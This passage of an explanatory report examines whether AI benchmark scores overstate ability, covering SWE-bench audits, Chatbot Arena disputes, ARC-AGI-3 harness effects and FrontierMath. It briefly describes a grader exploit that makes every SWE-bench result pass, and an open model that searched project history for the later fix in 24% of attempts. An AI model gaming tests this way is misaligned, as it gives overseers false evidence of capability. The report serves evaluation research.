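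The scores also came closer to measuring a single thing. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, finds the single factor that accounts for the most variation in scores. That factor accounted for 70% of the variation before the models were given the same practice and 86% after, and models' scores on it rose with pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues infer that much of the apparent variety in models' strengths comes from differences in what the models had practised.

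Much of this agreement arises because large models beat small ones at almost everything. Among models of similar size, the rankings agree far less:

| Parameters | Average τ without common practice | With common practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

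A τ of 0.28 means two benchmarks rank only 64% of model pairs in the same order. Someone choosing between two 7-billion-parameter models therefore can't rely on a single benchmark, even after the models have had equal practice. Zhang and colleagues also left out five benchmarks on which fine-tuning failed to improve more than a fifth of the models, so their averages cover only benchmarks where this kind of practice works.

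### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, and it isn't obvious what models should practise on instead. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replace the training set with reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, without their answers. The method has two stages:

1. **One solved example.** The model repeatedly attempts a single question whose answer is known, and a grader rewards correct attempts. This teaches it the format of the task.
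2. **Majority voting.** The model answers each test question 32 times. The method treats its most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it.

Training on test questions would normally be contamination, but here every model gets the same treatment, and the second stage never uses the correct answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on 250 of the MATH-500 problems and tested them on the other 250. The models scored nearly the same on both halves.

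Majority voting depends on the first stage because a model can earn the reward by always giving the same answer. Without the solved example, a small Qwen model on a clinical benchmark learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and was right 25% of the time.

With both stages, the method raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. Wang and Heckel then used it to examine claims that further training had made models better at reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that various research groups had trained further on mathematics. In published results, those versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. After all the models went through both stages, the gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the others.

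One model family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead after the alignment. Its developers had trained it on the output of a much stronger model. The method therefore doesn't make all models look equal, and some kinds of further training seem to add something that brief practice can't.

Wang and Heckel also tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its published score on MATH-500 was 0.6%, compared with 50.0% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. After the alignment, the two scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the gap shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. The 0.6% score probably reflects a failure to answer in the expected form more than an inability to do mathematics. But the scores from before the alignment come from the original papers, so different test conditions may explain some of the change.

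Familiarity matters in specialist subjects too. On the clinical benchmark, where a model must diagnose a patient from their history and test results, alignment raised MedGemma-3-4B's accuracy from 69.4% to 86%. Two small Qwen3 models reached about the same accuracy as doctors. A score can therefore understate, as well as overstate, what a model could do with a little preparation.

The Qwen mathematics results are harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues' evidence suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised many MATH-500 problems. The alignment may therefore be bringing out some memorised answers. Splitting MATH-500 in half doesn't rule this out, since the model could have seen both halves in pretraining. This doubt applies less to the Llama result.

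### Potential and performance as shipped

Testing models after giving them all the same practice measures how well each can do once someone has prepared it for a task, but most people use a model as its developer shipped it. Suppose one model scores 70% on a test and another 60%, and both score 72% after the same practice. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents can treat the two as equal. Someone who just opens the app will get better results from the first, at least on tasks like those in the test, and correcting for practice would hide that difference.

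Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend train-before-test as a complement to ordinary testing. But even in a model as released, familiarity with a test helps users only if their tasks resemble it. Few people ask a chatbot questions with four lettered options, so the newer models' advantage on MMLU probably helped users little. Practice with mathematics problems may well have helped them more.

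The gap between a base model's score and its potential also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how well models can score after post-training, given their pretraining compute. Base models are already close to that level on MMLU Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but well below it on MATH Level 5 and on IFEval, which tests instruction-following. Post-training makes a large difference to what users get on those two kinds of task, so a model's potential is a poor guide to how it performs before post-training.

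### Whether practice teaches the ability itself

Fine-tuning might teach a model the ability that the test is meant to measure. If it does, two models could score the same afterwards because the weaker one caught up, even though they originally differed in ability.

The best evidence against this explanation on MMLU is that the newer models' advantage disappeared without any fine-tuning, when the researchers changed only the question format. That change can't have taught the older models anything. Zhang and colleagues also measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text, on web pages and abstracts from 2025, which none of their models could have seen in training. A base model's perplexity before fine-tuning predicted its benchmark ranking afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78, so fine-tuning seems to reveal differences that already existed. For instruction-tuned models the average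 was only 0.51, which they attribute to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

The case is weaker for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a small model some mathematics as well as the format of the answers. If the developers of newer models used similar problems in pretraining, their models may have become better at school mathematics, not just more familiar with the test. The practice would still explain the models' advantage.

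Wang and Heckel's alignment is a short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics, so an aligned base model has also been trained in the subject. Their results show that published training methods achieve little that this alignment can't. The same question remains open, since both may teach only familiarity with the test or both may improve the same useful skill.

### How far to trust a missing difference

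Two groups can differ even when a study finds no significant difference between them. In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use a slightly different regression to estimate the newer models' advantage after the common fine-tuning, and they report standard errors. On MMLU the estimate is −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, so any real advantage is probably small. On GSM8K it is 0.0 with a standard error of 3.2, which is compatible with newer models being up to about 6 points better or worse. That range excludes most of the original 19-point advantage, but not a modest real improvement.

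The comparison also assumes that every model has practised enough for more practice to make little difference. If the practice given to all the models is too short or unsuitable, those that practised earlier will keep part of their lead, as may have happened on MMLU Pro. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that the practice was sufficient on MMLU and GSM8K, since the older models caught up. To check whether their fine-tuning settings had favoured the older models, they chose the best learning rate for each newer model and left the older models' settings unchanged. The MMLU difference moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

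On reasoning tasks, the choice of practice data can make a model look much better or worse. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. With their own method, changing the solved example moved the score by less than one point. Their method was also faster in a trial on GSM8K, taking 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning. But developers now advertise their models' results on programming and on tasks that take many steps with tools. Majority voting doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs may look completely different, and Wang and Heckel have not extended their method to tasks that take many steps with tools.

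### Closed models

Outsiders can't fully apply any of these methods to a model whose weights they can't train. Some commercial providers don't make fine-tuning easy, which Zhang and colleagues say is the providers' fault. They hope that wider use of train-before-test will give companies a reason to allow fine-tuning, but that doesn't yet help a reader who wants to compare two closed models.

A tester without access to a model's weights can still put solved examples in the prompt, which is a weaker form of practice than fine-tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, five examples raised the average agreement between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement that fine-tuning gave. Those models all had open weights and at most 14 billion parameters, so the benefit may differ for a leading commercial model that has already had extensive post-training.

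## Cases in which published scores misled

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so they usually learn that a score was misleading only when someone audits the benchmark or investigates how the developer got the result. The best-documented cases come from two coding benchmarks, a website where people vote on answers, and a set of puzzle games. Only one case, Meta's Llama 4 entry on the voting site, clearly involved a model tuned to what the benchmark rewards. In the others, the known causes are faulty tests, leaked answers or the software around the model, which make any targeted training hard to detect.

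### SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task comes from one of 12 public Python projects, where someone reported a problem and a programmer later fixed it. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen, and the changed code must pass both. The first set fails on the old code and checks whether the change solves the problem. The second set passes on the old code and checks whether the change has broken anything else.

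SWE-bench's tests come from the original projects, and some reject good solutions. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. These became SWE-bench Verified, and developers began to quote their scores on it when they released models.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

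| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the description leaves open | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
| The tests check for things the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check the fixes for three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

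The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a model had struggled with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82 and the other 418 were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% could gain only about three more points. These faults make models look less capable than they are, which is the opposite of what benchmark-targeted training does.

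OpenAI also found signs of contamination, which inflates scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a statement that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only the identification number of one task, Gemini reproduced parts of the description and the fix word for word.

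The 31 nearly impossible tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task test, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. Earlier models may have passed some of them too, so leaked knowledge doesn't necessarily explain the gain. OpenAI didn't estimate the total inflation, but it concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. It stopped reporting the scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a model can remember a task that it would have solved anyway.

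Nothing in the audit suggests that developers added these tasks to their training data to raise their scores. The projects are public and popular, and developers train on public code because it makes models better at programming. Even knowing when Django gained a parameter is useful to someone who works with Django. The case mainly shows contamination and faulty grading. If developers had trained on similar bugs from other projects, as Branford and Kraft report some people suspect, this kind of audit would not have found it.

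Graders can also pass work that should fail, as the Berkeley group showed by attacking agent benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on SWE-bench Verified that submits a nine-line file, which the testing software loads automatically and which changes every result to a pass. In a further experiment on four benchmarks, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

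These exploits show that a high score can mean little, but they don't show that any developer's published score came from one. But some models take shortcuts without being asked. Lambert mentions an open model that, in 24% of its SWE-bench attempts, searched the project's history for the fix that was added later.

### What 80% means when 30% of the tasks are broken

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. Its checks had found some leaked tasks in Pro, but fewer than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

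OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 tasks, then had two groups review them. In the first group, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement. This group found 200 broken tasks. The second group, experienced engineers working five to a task, found 249. Many of the faults, such as tests that required unstated details, had also appeared in the earlier audit. But some tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

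A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, which is more than the number of sound tasks by either count. The top model must therefore have passed many of the broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks the top model must have passed | At least 56 | At least 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault was a test that checks too little | About 30 | About 69 |

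Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, but apparently not all, since both reviews found too few tasks whose main fault was lenient tests. (The engineers often gave a task more than one label, so lenient tests may be more common than the last row suggests.) The model must have passed some of the other broken tasks in another way. It may have chosen the function name the tests expected because it fitted the project's conventions, or it may have remembered the original fix.

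Targeted training is another possible explanation. A model that has practised on thousands of tasks built in the same way from public projects could learn what their hidden tests usually require. That would raise its score on strict tests without making it much better at repairing software, although skill at guessing what a vague request requires would also help customers. OpenAI's audit can't distinguish the effect of such training from memory or good judgement. Separate pass rates for the sound tasks and for each kind of broken task would help separate these explanations, as would a check for fixes that contain names nobody could have inferred.

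Even if models had gone from failing all 249 broken tasks to passing all of them, this would explain only 34 of the 57 points, so at least 23 points must come from tasks that the engineers did not call broken. Some of those gains may also reflect leaked fixes or practice, and the filter may have missed some lenient tests, since it relied partly on records of failed attempts. Still, such a large rise would be hard to explain without some real improvement at this kind of task, though that doesn't establish whether a programmer would accept the code.

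### Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena

LM Arena, the voting website, was known as Chatbot Arena in early 2025. It has no fixed questions and no answer key, since visitors type whatever they like before they vote. The site then estimates a strength π for each model from all the votes, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

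On the site's published scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. A model can't memorise the answers to such a test, but training can make it appeal to voters' tastes.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Arena (quoted in Willison 2025). After users questioned the result, the site's operators published more than 2,000 of the contests behind it and said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (also quoted in Willison 2025). According to The Decoder (2025), the entry's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, although a small difference in score can move a model many places.

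Meta had partly disclosed this by ending the entry's name in "Experimental". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* also points out that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta used the score to advertise Maverick, and readers could easily assume that the downloadable version had earned it. The case combines two practices, tuning a version to what a benchmark rewards and publishing that version's score. LeCun later said that the team used different models for different benchmarks, which also suggests these practices.

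It is less certain that Meta tuned the model specifically for the Arena. A chatbot company has other reasons to want answers that people like, and Meta described the entry as a chat-optimised version. If those were its only reasons, though, it is odd that Meta released a different version.

### Private testing on the Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies used the Arena more generally, drawing on records of 2 million contests and covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

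"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta had 27 unreleased models on the main Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's ranking for models that can interpret images. The public saw a score only for a model the company chose to release, so a company could test many variants and release the one that scored highest.

To see how much a developer could gain by entering a model more than once, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

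LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that kept the higher score would be exploiting that noise, even if unintentionally.

The main disagreement is about how large this effect is. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of contests, so if LMArena is right, luck alone adds little.

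New votes remove the effect of luck but not the effect of a good fit to voters' tastes, because the new voters are likely to have the same tastes. LMArena sees this fit as an advantage, since the site helps companies find their best models. This holds to the extent that Arena voters resemble a model's eventual users. Singh and colleagues doubt that they do, saying that the site's users lean towards software developers and that a released sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

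LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, that this policy has been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing unreleased models during the months they observed. Willison criticised an earlier reply from LMArena for not addressing what he considered the main point, that companies can hide the scores of the variants they reject. The hidden scores would also help outsiders judge how well a company is doing.

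After the criticism, LMArena planned to mark a model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The score would stay provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes, which should remove most of the effect of luck on the score.

### Access to the Arena's questions

A company that runs its own model for the Arena can record every question people ask the model and use them in training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7% and 41 fully open models 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% by its own figures. The researchers' two open groups add up to 38.6%, so much of the dispute is about which models count as open.

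The site also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, appeared in more than 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

To find out whether training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of the same size, each with a different share of Arena data. They tested the resulting models on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each model's ArenaHard answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

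| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Aiming pretraining at a group of benchmarks similarly improved results on those benchmarks but worsened them elsewhere. But MMLU is a poor test of whether the training carried over, because practice at answering chat requests would teach a model little about law or chemistry. Open-ended requests from people who don't use the Arena would have been a better test.

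LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so it can't show what would happen on the Arena. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the Arena's human rankings. That correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data, so the size of the gain with human voters is unknown.

Some of the benefit could come from repeated questions. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. A company that trains on one month's questions will therefore have seen a few of the next month's, even though the Arena has no fixed set of questions.

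None of this proves that companies trained on their Arena data. Singh and colleagues think it likely, given how much a high rank is worth. They add that a company could benefit without training on the questions directly, for example by using them to decide how to weight its other data.

### One model and two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 handmade environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules by acting. The score reflects whether the player solves each level and how efficiently it does so compared with people.

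When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results for the model with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives scores for several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
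| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its models to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 versus $26,098).

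An experiment with an earlier model shows why memory matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

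ARC Prize used the same model both times, so the gap between Astra's scores can't show whether the model was trained for the benchmark. If Astra had been trained on similar puzzle games, the effects would have been in its weights for both tests. To check for such training, a tester would keep the harness the same and compare Astra's scores on these games with its scores on unfamiliar kinds of games.

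Training may still affect how well a model works with a particular harness. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, as they do in its products, and Lambert notes that testing a model in an unfamiliar harness can understate its ability. Astra's 62.7% score is useful for comparing it with other models under the same conditions, and its 99.9% score is useful for judging what it can do with the memory features its developer provides.

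An earlier ARC result did involve training on benchmark material. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that an o3 system scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. It also said that OpenAI had trained the system on the benchmark's public training set, so readers could take this into account.

Astra's score became misleading when people compared results from different harnesses. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark at 99.9%, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site made this mistake. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a gain of 55 points, but the mixed comparison made it look like 92.

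The Next Web also summarises a Fortune investigation, which found that OpenAI had changed five figures in its launch post after publication. One of them, Astra's hallucination rate, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called the practice benchmaxxing, using the word in a further sense that involves no training: rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was less critical, saying that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He proposed that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

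## Whether frontier scores overstate general ability

Each case so far concerns a single benchmark, so these cases can't show whether the leading models are generally less able than their scores suggest. One way to investigate is to compare benchmarks that developers had reason to aim at with benchmarks they probably ignored. If targeted training inflates scores, models should look more capable on the first group.

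### A search for gaming across benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made this comparison. Their main aim was to place models on a common scale even if they had taken different tests. They assumed that each model has a single level of capability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty, and that the two are related to scores by this equation:

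score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C_m | The capability of model m |
| D_b | The difficulty of benchmark b |
| α_b | How steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability |
| σ | The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100% |

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so their predicted WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

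To look for gaming, Ho and colleagues took only benchmarks from 2024 or later and split them into nine on which at least one of eight large developers had published a result and ten on which none of them had. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. To give the two estimates a common reference point, they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, and they repeated the analysis with different anchors.

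On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The researchers then split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each anchor, to see how often chance alone produced a difference that large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores selectively.

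They describe 0.12 units as a sixth of a year's progress. That matches their estimated rate since April 2024, 0.689 units a year, but at their main estimate of 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth, or about two and a half months. This is small compared with several years of progress but large compared with the differences between competitors. The ten most capable models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, and GPT-5 was 0.14 ahead of o3.

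### What the search could miss

Publishing a score is only a rough sign that a developer trained for the benchmark. Developers may report results on benchmarks they never prepared for, and preparing for one benchmark can raise scores on another. For example, the study puts OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, in the reported group, and puts OSUniverse, which tests much the same thing, in the unreported group. If a developer bought hundreds of computer-use environments to do well on OSWorld, its OSUniverse scores would probably rise too, and the difference between the two groups would shrink.

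The equation also hides any inflation that all models share. Suppose practice raised every model by δ units on the reported benchmarks. The term in brackets would become C_m + δ − D_b, which is the same as C_m − (D_b − δ), so the fit would treat those benchmarks as easier and leave the models' estimated capabilities unchanged. Using a reported benchmark as the anchor doesn't help, because the anchor is in both groups and would raise both estimates equally. The test can detect inflation only if some models have more of it than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found such a difference between older and newer models, but if competition pushes all the leading developers to train for the same benchmarks, their models could share much of the inflation.

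Nineteen benchmarks is also a very small sample. If the differences between random splits followed a bell curve, the average p-value of 0.22 would imply a standard deviation between 0.10 and 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted differences in both directions. A true gap of 0.3 units, more than half a year's progress, would be compatible with the result.

The researchers left out models heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, such as the many agent systems built for SWE-bench Verified. This makes sense for measuring general progress, but it excludes the most obvious candidates for benchmark gaming. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the work and employs two of its five authors.

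The study makes it unlikely that some leading developers, but not others, inflated their scores on well-known benchmarks by the equivalent of a year or two through practice that did not help on other tests. Such inflation would probably have produced a gap. The study provides much less evidence about moderate inflation or about practice that every developer shares.

### A common factor in the scores

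A model that scores well on one benchmark tends to score well on others, which one might not expect if training for benchmarks taught only narrow skills. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

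Some of this agreement arises because many of the benchmarks cover models released years apart, and a 2025 model will rank above one from 2019 on almost any test. Zhang and colleagues likewise found much less agreement between rankings when they compared only models of similar size.

Ho and colleagues' combined capability score also predicts results outside the data used to make it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified predicted worse than using the average for every model would have, though few models had both results. Combining many tests seems to average out some of each test's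 peculiarities, perhaps including the effects of training aimed at it.

However, a common factor doesn't show why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component accounts for about half the variation in scores, and describes two worlds that could produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that improves it improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and developers have to work on each one separately. The scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities, so developers work on them all.

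The essay finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller component. Models that rank high on it do well at operating computers and office tasks, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models dominate the top of the list, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. However, the component is only borderline significant, and that description of Claude is out of date because an Anthropic model led on FrontierMath by June 2026. This change doesn't settle the question either, since Anthropic may have started to train harder on mathematics.

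In the deep world, high scores on 20 benchmarks are good evidence that a model will do well on a twenty-first task that nobody prepared it for. In the contingent world, they are evidence only about those 20 kinds of task, and how well the model does on another kind depends on whether the developer worked on it. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention than other tests, so a collection of well-known unusual tests would be biased towards failure.

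### FrontierMath and its held-out problems

Mathematics provides some of the strongest evidence that models can do more than repeat answers. But a private benchmark guards against memorisation only if the developer can't see it, and OpenAI could see most of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions and has the statements and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch set aside for independent testing. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems used for testing in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, and Epoch holds out the other 20.

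Most of the mathematicians who wrote the questions had believed that only Epoch would use them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the institute should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians.

Held-out problems provide a direct test of whether access helped OpenAI's models. If it did, the models should score higher on the problems OpenAI has than on those it doesn't, unless the two groups differ in difficulty. With so few problems, only a very large advantage would be visible. A model that solves half of all such problems would have a standard error of 7 percentage points on 50 of them and 11 on 20. The comparison would also miss any benefit from practising on new problems in the same style, since that would help equally on both groups.

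On a corrected version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch ran both models with its own harness. OpenAI's access evidently wasn't necessary for a high score, although it may still have helped OpenAI.

### Problems nobody had solved

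A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but it isn't always obvious which problems are unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, said in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about.

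Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a more careful test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and which he considered especially interesting and difficult. Mathematicians had studied most of them closely, which makes a forgotten solution less likely. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A model has to prove or disprove it, and a program checks every step, so a plausible but faulty argument gets no credit. Models had one attempt at each conjecture, no internet access, and limits of $300 and 72 hours.

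A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra's prices weren't public yet, and the testers had estimated them at about half the true figure, so they recalculated the costs and excluded a third success that had cost $405.

The third conjecture, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

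In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That total leaves out the number and cost of failed attempts, so the earlier result of 2 out of 68 is a better measure of what one model could do under known conditions.

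The low score may understate Astra's mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the prose version could cite. A model might find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean.

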